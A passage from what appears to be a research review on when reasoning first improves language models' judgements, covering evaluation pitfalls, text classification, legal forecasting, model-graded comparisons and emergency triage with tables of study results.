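| BIG-Bench Hard | 92.0 | 84.0 | 75.9 | 39 | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |
| HotpotQA | 66.0 | 63.5 | 63.9 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The assumption behind the formula holds only roughly. Across the panel on MATH-500, long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, forced answers were right 17.7% of the time and chains of thought 46.9%, so the accuracy of the long answers was about 70% of the way from that of forced answers to that of chains of thought. Even so, the correction made the two rankings of models much more similar. Out of 406 pairs of models, the number in the wrong order fell from 84 to 24 on MATH-500 and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

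On HotpotQA the correction did not help. Reasoning made little difference there. On average, the panel gained 0.9 points from it when compared with requested direct answers and lost 1.3 when compared with forced ones. The correction multiplies the gain by a number between 0 and 1, so it cannot turn a loss into a gain. Length was also a poor sign of reasoning, because many of the answers are long names. Only 20% of the answers longer than 16 tokens contained a reasoning step, and a limit of 64 tokens missed 87% of the answers that did. The choice of direct answer still reversed the order of 21% of model pairs, because the models' gains were all close to zero and very small shifts could reorder them.

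### What changes when the answer is a judgement

These results come mostly from mathematics and logic, where written steps help a lot and the model has to produce its own answer. Setting a triage level or deciding a claim means choosing from a short list, and models reason unprompted much less often when they are given the options.

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models on yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and free-response mathematics problems. GPT-5.5 judged whether any text around each answer contained an inference. The table's second column covers models with their thinking mode off and no further instruction, and the third adds a request to answer directly without any reasoning. The last column shows how much accuracy four of the models lost when the researchers started the reply for them instead of making that request.

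| Type of answer | Replies with visible reasoning, thinking off | Replies with visible reasoning, strict request | Accuracy lost by starting the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% | 9.3 points |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% | 12.8 points |
| Free answer | 99.7% | 62.0% | 38.8 points |

Rewriting multiple-choice mathematics questions as yes/no questions about a proposed answer also reduced the share of Qwen3-32B's replies with visible reasoning, from 87% to 37%.

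The first row of the table matters most for judgement. The strict request had already removed nearly all visible reasoning from the yes/no answers, so losing that reasoning cannot explain why starting the reply lowered the score by another 9.3 points. The method itself probably caused some of the drop, because some models left the box empty or unclosed, or reasoned inside it, and the researchers scored only the first box even if the model corrected itself afterwards. Forced answers can therefore make direct verdicts look worse than they are and exaggerate the gain from reasoning. Starting the reply can also raise scores. In tests by Ariel and colleagues, one Qwen model that almost never showed working scored 36.2% on MATH-500 when asked for the answer and 50.7% when they began its reply.

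For judgement tasks, evaluators can therefore reasonably start by asking for the verdict alone and checking the length of the replies, but they need to make that check for each model. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B showed reasoning in 4% of its replies to multiple-choice humanities questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 83%. Lei and colleagues' yes/no questions were also mostly short and factual, whereas a long patient record with a list of criteria may lead a model to go through the criteria in writing.

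Ariel and colleagues conclude that the right method depends on the purpose. An organisation that will ask for the verdict alone should measure the gain against answers requested that way, even if some contain reasoning, because those are the answers it will get. Someone who wants to know what a model can judge without writing out its reasoning should use only answers that contain none.

### Models that always reason

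An evaluator cannot reliably get direct answers from some of the strongest models. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models that return an error when a developer tries to switch thinking off. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Fable 5.2 also returns an error if the developer writes the start of its reply, so an evaluator cannot force a direct answer that way. In Anthropic's tests, telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above.

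If a model always reasons, a study can compare more reasoning with less, but it cannot measure the reasoning gain as defined here. OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol that set reasoning effort to "none". Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide to its Gemini 3 and earlier models, says that developers cannot turn off thinking in Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that the "minimal" setting on smaller models does not guarantee that thinking is off. Smaller models do tend to give developers more control. OpenAI still accepts "none" for GPT-6.1 Terra, and Claude Haiku 5.5 can run without thinking except at its two highest effort settings.

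### Other traps

Because of these restrictions, a study may compare a flagship that reasons with a small model that answers at once. In the first section, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 8.5 points more than Jev, but the two differ in size, training, developer and reasoning. A cleaner test uses the same weights in both conditions. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) did this for five model families by changing only the reasoning setting, though the "instant" condition for Gemini 3 Flash was its minimal setting, which still allows a little reasoning.

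**Empty thinking tags.** Models with a thinking mode usually put their reasoning between two markers. Some researchers fill that space with a ready-made sentence saying that the thinking is finished, and treat what follows as a direct answer. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) did this but kept an instruction to reason step by step in the prompt. The model can therefore reason in its visible reply, so the method compares short reasoning with long reasoning. Training a model to have a separate "no-think" mode does not guarantee bare answers either. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), the version trained to be briefer in this mode still had an output length of 942, far more than a bare answer needs. Its accuracy was 61% in this mode and 84% with thinking on.

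Marking software often accepts an answer only in a fixed form. When Ariel and colleagues asked a Qwen model with 125 billion weights for direct answers on GSM8K, it left out the required box in 31,129 of 38,251 replies. Under strict marking, the model scored 11.4% with direct answers and 96.8% with a chain of thought, a gain of 85.4 points. When the marking also accepted answers outside the box, the scores were 40.2% and 97.0%, so nearly 29 points of the apparent gain came from the missing box. A triage study would make the same mistake if it rejected "level 2" because the software expected "2". Length limits can cause the opposite error by making reasoned answers look worse. Among eight models with a thinking mode, 11.4% of the reasoned replies on GSM8K hit the limit before they finished, and the researchers marked them wrong.

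A prompt that asks for reasoning is longer than one that doesn't, and the extra text alone can change a verdict. In Greenblatt's tests, repeating a problem in the prompt improved immediate answers. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with an instruction of the same length that did not ask for reasoning.

The same model can give different verdicts to the same prompt, even when the software always picks the most likely token. Ariel and colleagues regenerated 50 long replies from the 125-billion-weight Qwen model. Only one was identical, and nine switched from right to wrong or the reverse. Such changes barely affect an average over thousands of questions, but a study of judgement may have only a few hundred cases, so they could affect its results more.

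It helps to count the cases where only one of the two answers is right. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) did this for models that grade other models' replies. On ordinary chat, the verdicts with and without thinking were both right in 93.43% of cases and both wrong in 2.10%. Only the thinking verdict was right in 2.66%, and only the direct verdict in 1.82%, so thinking raised accuracy by 0.84 percentage points. If there had been 1,000 cases, that would be about 27 against 18, and two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in four. It also helps to compare any difference with the variation between identical calls, as Morla and colleagues did, before treating it as real.

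**Contested reference labels.** Suppose the expert who supplies the reference verdicts is wrong on a share e of yes/no cases, and these errors are unrelated to the model's. A model whose true accuracy is a will then agree with the expert at a rate of

e + (1 − 2e) × a

so the study shrinks any true gain by the factor 1 − 2e. If the expert is wrong on 10% of cases, a true gain of 5 points looks like 4, and if the expert is wrong on 25%, it looks like 2.5.

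Errors in the labels are a bigger problem when they are related to the model's own errors. Labels that a busy nurse or assessor assigned quickly may rest on the same surface cues as a model's direct answers. A model that takes the sweating into account when it reasons, and moves the diabetic patient to level 2, would then be marked wrong if the recorded level were 3. Moral dilemmas may have no correct answer, in which case a study can only report whether reasoning changed the verdict. People can disagree about even simple labels. Ariel and colleagues asked two people to sort replies by whether they contained reasoning, using written rules, and the two agreed on 82% of them.

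### Checklist for reading a comparison

| Question to ask | If not |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers stop the model from reasoning in the direct condition, or report how long its replies were? | The reasoning gain is probably too small. |
| If they started the model's reply, did they check that this did not spoil its answers? | On verdicts, the gain may be too large. |
| Did both conditions use the same weights? | The difference includes everything else that separates the models. |
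| Did the marking accept correct answers in an unexpected format, and allow enough room for the reasoning to finish? | The gain can be wrong in either direction. |
| Apart from the request to reason, were the two prompts alike in length and content? | The extra text may have caused the difference. |
| Is the difference larger than repeated calls and the number of cases would produce by chance? | There may be no real gain. |
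| Do independent experts usually agree with the reference verdicts? | A real gain may look smaller, or even like a loss. |

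## Which kinds of judgement improve when the model reasons first?

Reasoning first reliably improves a model's answers to questions that involve a calculation or a formal rule. On other questions the average gain is small, but it varies widely between tasks and models. The gain is hard to predict for tasks that rely heavily on judgement, because many of them mix steps a model could check with impressions it can't.

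### Mathematics and logic against everything else

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, with 1,218 comparisons in total. A chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, which a computer program could solve exactly, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other tasks, models averaged 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without one.

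The survey's gains could be too high because researchers are more likely to publish a prompting method that works, or too low because some direct answers contain unrequested reasoning. Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets, and checked that the direct answers came early in the replies. The gain from reasoning reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 41.6 on competition mathematics. There was little or no gain on questions of common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension.

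On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, up to 95% of the gain from reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's reply. On the rest, direct answers were almost as accurate. Reasoning therefore helped mainly with mathematics, but the equals sign is a poor way to predict which questions will benefit, since it may appear only after the model starts to reason.

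To find out why reasoning helps with mathematics and logic, the researchers separated planning from carrying out the plan. A model first wrote a plan, such as a short Python program containing the quantities in the problem. Then it either answered immediately, worked through the plan in writing, or passed the plan to software that ran it. On many datasets, most of the gain came from working through the plan in writing and little came from having the plan. Running the plan with software usually did better still. So a chain of thought mainly helps a model carry out steps and keep track of the results.

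Some of the exceptions in these tests look more like judgement. MuSR is a set of long stories with questions, and one type of story is a murder mystery in which the culprit must have had a motive, the means and an opportunity. Deciding whether a character had a motive takes common sense, but the rule for combining the three findings is fixed. Reasoning moderately improved results on these mysteries, and the gain on MuSR was statistically reliable for 6 of the 14 models. The laptop claim also has three conditions that must all hold.

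The survey's evidence on grading is mixed. Reasoning did not improve essay scoring in two papers. It greatly improved dialogue rating in a third, but that paper used a private dataset.

The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and most of them reasoned only because they were prompted to. Newer models trained to reason show the same pattern, with a somewhat larger gain outside mathematics. On the common-sense trick questions in *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking added 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. Chen and colleagues measured a similar gain of 5.4 points for Qwen3.8-27B across 87 mostly practical tasks.

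The effect of reasoning varies widely within these averages. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 33.3 points on *BrainBench* questions about what a speaker really intends, but lost 20.0 on questions about how far a word or phrase applies. Each category probably contains few questions, so both figures are rough, but they suggest that "common sense" is too broad a category for predicting whether reasoning will help.

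### Sorting short texts

Text classification is a good test of the claim because it needs no calculation and covers both obvious and subtle cases. Guo and colleagues ran four small models and five large ones on five classification datasets. They compared a prompt that asked for exactly one label with six methods that had the model reason first. The simplest added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Another allowed a chain of up to 2,048 tokens, and the most elaborate took votes among several chains or searched through branching lines of argument.

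The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the five large models gained by reasoning first. Each range runs from the smallest gain among them to the largest.

| Task | Step by step, average | Range | Long chain, average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 0.6 | −1.3 to 2.4 | 1.1 | −0.6 to 4.2 |
| Type of answer a question calls for | 0.5 | −0.5 to 2.8 | 1.4 | −0.8 to 3.0 |
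| Positive or negative sentence | −0.1 | −1.0 to 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.8 to 1.1 |
| Irony in tweets | −0.5 | −4.6 to 4.9 | 2.3 | −3.5 to 8.4 |
| Sarcasm in tweets | 1.5 | −2.6 to 8.1 | 5.9 | −1.0 to 15.8 |

On the first three tasks, a few words are usually enough to determine the answer, and reasoning made little difference. Detecting irony and sarcasm is closer to judgement, because a tweet's literal meaning conflicts with its likely intention. The average gain from a long chain of reasoning was larger on these tasks, but it came mostly from two models. On sarcasm, Kimi-K2 gained 15.8 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 12.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Max each lost about one.

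Part of this spread may arise because some models reasoned before giving their "direct" answers. Guo and colleagues report each model's score per token, so the number of tokens can be calculated. For each direct answer about a question's type, Kimi-K2 used about 14 tokens, GPT-5.2 about 105 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 370. A label takes only a few tokens, so GPT-5.2 and Gemini were probably doing hidden reasoning. If so, their measured gains from reasoning are too small, and Kimi-K2's gain is a better estimate of what reasoning adds.

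The small models' results are another reason for caution. Guo and colleagues describe some of their gains on sarcasm as enormous, including one of 112% for Qwen3-8B. That is a relative change, from a score of 32 to 68 out of 100. The accuracy figures for simple step-by-step reasoning, in per cent, show how low some of the starting points were.

| Model | Sarcasm, direct answer | Sarcasm, step by step |
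|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.5 | 55.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 28.6 | 50.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.5 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1 | 58.6 |

With only two labels, random guessing would score about 50%. Gemma and Qwen scored far below that, which suggests that their direct answers strongly favoured one label, probably "sarcastic". Llama's direct answers were much better, but reasoning lowered its score by 21 points. After reasoning, all four models scored between 50% and 59%. Reasoning seems to have removed a bias without making the models much better at recognising sarcasm. Adjusting how readily the models apply the label might have done the same without extra tokens.

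Elaborate reasoning often reduced accuracy on easy tasks. When GPT-4o-mini searched through branching arguments to decide the topic of a news story, its accuracy fell from 83% to 49%. Guo and colleagues found that the two simpler methods, a single chain of reasoning and a vote among several chains, typically gained 1 to 3% on large models. The more elaborate strategies used 10 to 100 times as many tokens.

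### Judgements that stay the same or get worse

Reasoning also lowers accuracy on some tasks that involve pictures. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with chains of thought on 12 kinds of task, using 14 models without built-in reasoning. On average, reasoning lowered accuracy by 4.6 points when the model had to locate something in an image, 4.8 when it had to count objects, and 3.3 on questions that combined an image with general knowledge. It raised accuracy by 6.1 points in mathematics, 2.9 in science and 4.9 when the model had to compare several images.

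To see what goes wrong, the researchers divided long chains of thought into ten equal parts and marked where the models rechecked the picture and where they rechecked their own argument. The models rechecked their argument most about halfway through, but rechecked the picture steadily less as the chain went on. They also gave increasing attention to their own text and less to the image. When the researchers hid a crucial part of the picture, the models expressed more doubt but still seldom declined to answer.

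A model might therefore read an insurer's photograph of corroded laptop keys better if it answers directly. The same drift might happen with text, if a model that has written 2,000 tokens about a patient attends more to its own summary than to the patient's record. This is an inference, because Jin and colleagues studied only images.

People also judge some things worse when they think them through in words. A witness who describes a face, for example, may become worse at recognising it. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues report that a chain of thought can lower a model's performance on tasks where thinking makes people worse. The relevant pattern in these tasks seems to be hard to put into words. Marking an essay by overall impression might be such a task, which would fit the two essay studies in the survey, but nobody has shown that this explains their results.

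Reasoning changed verdicts on moral dilemmas less than one might expect. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments* measured agreement between five models with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Alpha was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it. On the 21 dilemmas that divided the models most, it rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but that increase was not statistically reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. The amount of reasoning varied widely, from an average of 33 tokens per answer for the Claude model to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

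Reasoning made the verdicts of three of the five models depend less on the demographic details of the people in the story, and it made no model's verdicts depend on them more. This matters for claims and loans even if overall accuracy stays the same, because two customers with the same facts should get the same decision.

Reasoning doesn't help when the model fails to make the necessary check. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how strongly a source swayed three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B, with thinking on and off. A source with an unsound method had almost no influence, but in all four models and both modes, a source with bogus numbers had nearly as much influence as a sound one. Reasoning may therefore not catch a repair invoice with impossible figures unless the prompt tells the model to check the arithmetic.

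### Legal judgement

Very few studies of legal judgement compare reasoned answers with direct ones, though legal decisions look like good candidates for reasoning first, because a judge has to find the facts, apply rules to them and justify the result. The survey by Sprague and colleagues includes a comparison on a task about arguments in civil procedure, where reasoning gave an unusually large gain for a task outside mathematics and logic. In their own tests, reasoning made little or no difference on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Neither task involves deciding a full case.

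Two studies of full cases instead compare different kinds of reasoning. In a benchmark of multi-step legal reasoning, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 19 models the facts of Chinese insider-trading cases, drawn from 1,389 official decisions. Even their standard prompt asked for a complete chain of reasoning. A second prompt added a path that legal experts laid out, from the origin of the inside information to the penalty. A third told the model to design its own path and follow it.

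The expert path helped some models and hurt others. The scores below measure the coherence of the written analysis from 0 to 100.

| Model | Standard prompt | Expert path |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 89.0 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 58.1 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.0 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 62.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.7 | 59.9 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B were trained to reason. Legal experts who read the outputs found that imposing an expert-designed reasoning path on such models led them to misapply legal provisions and invent parts of the analysis. The models did better with paths they designed themselves. Insurers and banks therefore have reason to test a fixed reasoning template before imposing it on a model that already reasons well.

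These scores are weak evidence of whether the decisions were right, because they measure the written analysis and not the outcome. DeepSeek-R1 also assigned the scores, grading its own work along with that of the other models, though its grades matched those of legal experts on 88% of a sample of 380 outputs.

The other study, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), did check outcomes. It asked GPT-5.4 to forecast judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of expression. The model read the court's summary of the facts and predicted whether the state had violated the applicant's rights. One prompt gave no guidance on how to reason, the second set out the steps that an expert recommended, and the third made the model derive the steps from the court's own guide.

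| Prompt | Hidden reasoning (tokens) | Law students' rating of the analysis (out of 5) | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1,709 | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's steps | 2,016 | 4.45 | 77% |
| Steps from the guide | 3,550 | 4.22 | 77% |

A program that forecast a violation every time would also have been right on 77% of the cases. There were only 22 cases, and the first prompt led by one. Better analysis and twice as much hidden reasoning therefore brought no visible improvement in the verdicts, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate gain. Because GPT-5.4 reasoned under every prompt, the study can't show how well it would have done by answering directly. The study does show that a persuasive written analysis is weak evidence of a correct decision.

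### Models that grade other models' answers

Developers often use one model to judge another's answers, for example to choose the better of two replies to a user. Among judgement-heavy tasks, this one has the most evidence on reasoning, because large sets of reply pairs with a known preference already exist. The studies appear to disagree about whether reasoning helps.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* strongly supports reasoning first. It tested small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, with thinking on and off. On a multilingual set of reply pairs, thinking raised accuracy by 8.88 points, from 75.57% to 84.45%. On RewardBench, a widely used English set, the 4-billion-weight model gained about 10.5 points on average. The gains, shown in the table in percentage points, differ greatly by category.

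| Category | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 19.1 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Hard chat | 2.1 | 13.5 | 18.7 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 18.8 | 21.1 | 19.0 |

For the largest of the three models, nearly 90% of the average gain from reasoning comes from hard chat and from mathematics and code. The gain on ordinary chat shrinks as the model grows, because the larger model's direct answers are already 95% accurate. Larger models gain more on hard chat, where the pairs of replies involve subtle differences and trade-offs, such as a correct reply against a more stylish one. The smallest model scored below 50% on these pairs even with reasoning, so it seems to have lacked the ability it needed for reasoning to help.

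Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, are more sceptical. They compared Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights, with thinking on and off, on RewardBench and two other sets. Reasoning gave the largest gains for its cost in mathematics and code. On safety and knowledge the gains were small, and reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. Reasoning can help only where the two modes disagree, and there was less to gain from those cases as the models grew, because the larger models' direct verdicts were already better.

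From individual cases, Zhang and colleagues identified three patterns:

- Reasoning helps when the judge has to verify something, such as each step of a proof or whether a program runs correctly.
- It is redundant when the better reply is obvious from the surface, as with many factual questions.
- It does harm when the judge widens the question and brings in considerations that don't matter.

The judgement of the invented laptop claim in the first section went wrong in the third way, because the chain of thought gave too much weight to the open cup. Zhang and colleagues then trained a program that decides case by case whether the judge should reason.

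Although their conclusions differ, both studies find that reasoning first brings large gains in mathematics and code and little on safety. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports a high average gain because two of its four categories improve a great deal and its models are very small. The average would be lower with a different mixture of questions or larger models. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a test of judges that see images as well as text, gave similar results. Models with 8 billion weights improved throughout when they reasoned. At around 30 billion weights, one model family showed no significant improvement, and the other judged mathematics-like answers better and open-ended ones slightly worse.

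The two papers also measure computation differently. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* counts arithmetic operations, including those needed to read the prompt and both replies, and finds that thinking usually takes less than three times as many as a direct verdict. Zhang and colleagues count tokens, and on three sets of reply pairs thinking used 3.4, 4.7 and 11.2 times as many as a direct verdict.

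The largest model in either study has 8 billion weights, so neither shows what happens with the strongest current models. In these results, the gains from reasoning first tend to shrink on easy comparisons but continue where the judge has to check an answer.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured judges' consistency, which requires no reference verdicts. For 650 questions with six answers each, they had judges compare every pair of answers twice, reversing the order the second time. A judge was inconsistent on a pair if it chose a different answer when the order changed. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, and one model wrote all six in the hard set. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 models, was inconsistent on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones.

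Feng and colleagues varied reasoning effort in only one model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and found that raising the effort from low to high made it slightly more consistent. Across the 13 models, the less consistent judges also made more errors against known preferences, with a rank correlation of 0.89, though a judge can be consistent and wrong, for instance by always preferring the longer reply.

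The same study suggests that unstable criteria cause much of the inconsistency. When a judge wrote one list of criteria for each question and applied it to every pair, its contradictions fell by 16.1%. Without a fixed list, a judge might reward brevity in one comparison and thoroughness in the next. Writing the criteria is a form of reasoning, but the judge only has to do it once per question.

Criteria that people write can work even better. On the safety category, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* gave the judge a checklist of what makes a good refusal and which evasions to penalise. The 4-billion-weight model was 95.3% accurate with the checklist and no thinking, compared with 87.7% with thinking and no checklist. For the 1.7-billion-weight model, the figures were 84.5% and 71.7%. The checklist did not help the smallest model. When a verdict depends on an organisation's own policy,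 as in insurance, spelling out the policy may help the model more than giving it time to think.

Reasoning made the judges harder to mislead. In one test, the researchers had a model lengthen the worse of the two replies. The 4-billion-weight judge kept its verdict 73.9% of the time without thinking and 83.5% with it. Thinking also helped when the prompt contained a false cue, such as a statement that 90% of people preferred one reply. This resistance is a separate benefit from higher average accuracy, and it could matter more where customers have a reason to influence the verdict.

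People are inconsistent on this task too. When Feng and colleagues had different graduate students judge the same pair in opposite orders, the students' verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. On such close comparisons, checking a model against one person's verdicts would hide much of any real improvement.

### Task features that predict a gain

The evidence supports some predictions better than others. In the table, "tested" means researchers compared reasoned and direct answers on tasks with that feature, and "inferred" means the prediction extends those results to tasks the studies didn't include.

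| Feature of the task | Likely effect of reasoning first | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict depends on checking a calculation or a chain of steps | Large gain | Mathematics and code, both in solving problems and in judging answers | Invoices, doses and dates in a claim or patient record |
| A fixed rule combines several findings | Moderate gain | Logic problems and murder mysteries | Insurance policies, statutes and eligibility rules |
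| Cues or criteria conflict | Gain in some models, loss in others | Hard chat comparisons in small models, irony and sarcasm | Triage and questions of reasonable care |
| One cue settles the matter | Close to zero | News topics, sentiment and most common-sense questions | Routine claims and clear emergencies |
| The verdict depends on how something looks | Small loss | Locating and counting objects in images | Photographs of damage |
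| The verdict is an overall impression that is hard to put into words | Possible loss | Tasks on which thinking also makes people worse | Marking essays by general quality |

Conflict between criteria is the least certain of these features and the most typical of judgement-heavy tasks. The hard chat results are the best evidence that reasoning helps with such conflicts, but they come from models with at most 4 billion weights. The category also mixes trade-offs with plain errors that a careful reader could catch, so the gain may come from finding errors rather than weighing criteria. To separate the two, a study would need pairs of error-free replies that differ only in which criteria they satisfy.

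How much reasoning helps depends as much on how well the model answers directly as on the task. A model that already gets 95% of its direct answers right has little to gain, and a model that lacks the relevant ability can reason at length without benefit. The largest gains come when a model has the ability but fails to use it when answering directly.

The diabetic patient's cues conflict, so the effect of reasoning on his case depends on the model. In the laptop claim, the deadline is a calculation, the three conditions form a fixed rule, and reasonable care is closer to an overall impression. An organisation could have the model reason about the dates and the rule, but judge care without reasoning first, using written examples of careless and ordinary behaviour. The studies here tested the parts of this arrangement separately, but not together.

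## Does reasoning improve medical triage and the reading of patient records?

Studies have produced conflicting results on whether reasoning first improves clinical judgement. In the most closely controlled study of triage, thinking mode mostly lowered agreement with the correct urgency levels. In a much larger study of hospital patients, ChatGPT did better in Thinking mode than in Instant mode. When models read patient records, a prompt to reason step by step usually lowered their scores, but built-in thinking raised them. Much of the conflict arises because the studies compared different things.

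### The Emergency Severity Index

The five-level scale in the diabetic patient's case is the Emergency Severity Index, which most American emergency departments use. It works as a series of questions. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave their models this version:

- **Step A.** Does the patient need life-saving treatment at once, such as help with breathing? If so, the level is 1.
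- **Step B.** Is the situation high-risk, is the patient confused or drowsy, or is the patient in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2.
- **Step C.** How many kinds of resource will the patient need? Laboratory tests count as one, and so does each type of scan, a drip, an injected drug or a specialist's opinion. With none the level is 5, and with one it is 4. With two or more, the nurse goes on to Step D.
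- **Step D.** Are the vital signs in the danger zone? For an adult, that means a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or blood oxygen below 92%. If so, the level is 2, and otherwise it is 3.

The 58-year-old man with indigestion does not need life-saving treatment, so Step A rules out level 1. At Step B, he is level 2 if the nurse sees sweating and indigestion in a man with diabetes as a possible heart attack. If she doesn't, but expects to order a heart tracing and blood tests, he needs two resources, and his pulse of 104 raises him to level 2 at Step D. (The prompt made this upgrade automatic, whereas a nurse only has to consider it.) But if she thinks it is ordinary indigestion and expects to order only the heart tracing, he is level 4 at Step C, and his pulse isn't considered.

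The index structures the nurse's judgement but does not replace it, because it has no formula for "high-risk" and she has to predict which tests a doctor will want. If her first impression of the complaint is wrong, she may choose the triage level before she considers later facts.

### Triage as a conversation unfolds

Most tests of AI triage give the model a finished record. A nurse starts with much less information and learns the rest by asking questions and taking measurements. Srirag and colleagues tested six models in both situations. They used language models to turn 425 records from a database of real emergency visits, with roughly equal numbers at each triage level, into conversations of about 20 turns between a nurse and a patient. Two clinicians also wrote 50 conversations by hand. The models gave a triage level after the first four turns, which contain the patient's main complaint,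 and again after a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the remaining turns.

The table shows weighted kappa on the 425 cases. For the direct answers, the researchers switched thinking off.

| Model | Finished record, direct | Whole conversation, direct | Whole conversation, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.346 | 0.289 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.332 | 0.309 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 | 0.457 | 0.393 |
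| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.612 | 0.339 | 0.244 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.638 | 0.391 | 0.321 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.604 | 0.347 | 0.316 |

Every model did far worse when given the conversation than when given the patient record it was based on. Good results on complete cases may therefore be weak evidence of how well models handle live triage. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, from October 2026, six models were right on 89% of 50 complete cases.

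Once the models had read the whole conversation, thinking lowered agreement for all six, although the uncertainty ranges overlap for each model taken alone. Srirag and colleagues write that thinking gave a minor gain for Gemma-4-E4B, the smallest Gemma model, but their table of scores shows a loss at every checkpoint, including a fall from 0.385 to 0.186 after the opening turns. The small gain appears under a different prompt, which told the model to extract the clinical facts and make a plan before answering.

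On the simulated conversations, GPT-5.5 was the only model that thinking helped at any point. The gain was clearest after the opening turns, when its kappa rose from 0.316 to 0.366. At the same point in the clinicians' conversations, its kappa rose from 0.522 to 0.692. But there were only 50 of these conversations, so the score without thinking could plausibly lie between 0.27 and 0.74. By the end of the clinicians' conversations, GPT-5.5 again did worse with thinking (0.405) than without (0.481).

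In a further test on 50 of the simulated conversations, the models could either give a triage level at each checkpoint or wait for more of the conversation. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, reached a kappa of 0.295, and the two smallest models scored close to zero. Three clinicians who read the same conversations under the same rules scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943, with the lowest score coming from a doctor with three months of emergency experience. The clinicians tended to wait until late in the conversation, while most models usually decided by the halfway point.

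The models were tested with thinking switched off, so we can't tell from this test whether thinking would have narrowed the gap. The simulated conversations may also make the urgency level clearer than real patients do, because the software wrote them from cases whose level was already known. That would not explain why the models did so much worse than people on the same text.

### Anchoring on the chief complaint

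Anchoring means relying too heavily on the first information one receives. Srirag and colleagues tested for it by deleting and moving parts of the conversations. Deleting turns from the middle barely changed the models' agreement with the correct triage levels. Deleting the first four turns lowered that agreement, measured by kappa, by 0.02 to 0.21 at the first checkpoint, and putting those turns back at the end restored it. The researchers concluded that the models anchor their triage level on the chief complaint, the patient's main reason for coming.

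At the end of the conversation, there is weaker evidence that models anchor on the opening itself. Models that had read everything except the first four turns lost only 0.01 to 0.09. They could probably work out the complaint from the later turns, since all six could write a reasonable version of it from those turns alone. The results therefore fit a broader failure, in which a model identifies the complaint wherever it appears and then gains almost nothing from the other evidence.

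The models did notice the other evidence. When the researchers asked Claude and GPT to list warning signs in the later turns, the two agreed on an average of 3.8 for each level-1 patient and 1.8 for each level-5 patient. The difficulty lay in turning such facts into a level. The researchers measured this in the four open models as the surprisal of the correct level:

surprisal = −ln p(correct level)

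Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct level, so a higher surprisal means a lower probability. Between the first and last checkpoints, average surprisal on the simulated conversations rose by 0.74 for Qwen-3.5-9B and by 1.82 for Gemma-4-31B, and the increases for the other two models were in between. For Qwen, a typical probability for the correct level fell from about 11% to 5%. Guessing evenly among the five levels would give 20%. A few near-certain mistakes can dominate this average, so some of the rise may come from models becoming more confident in levels that were already wrong.

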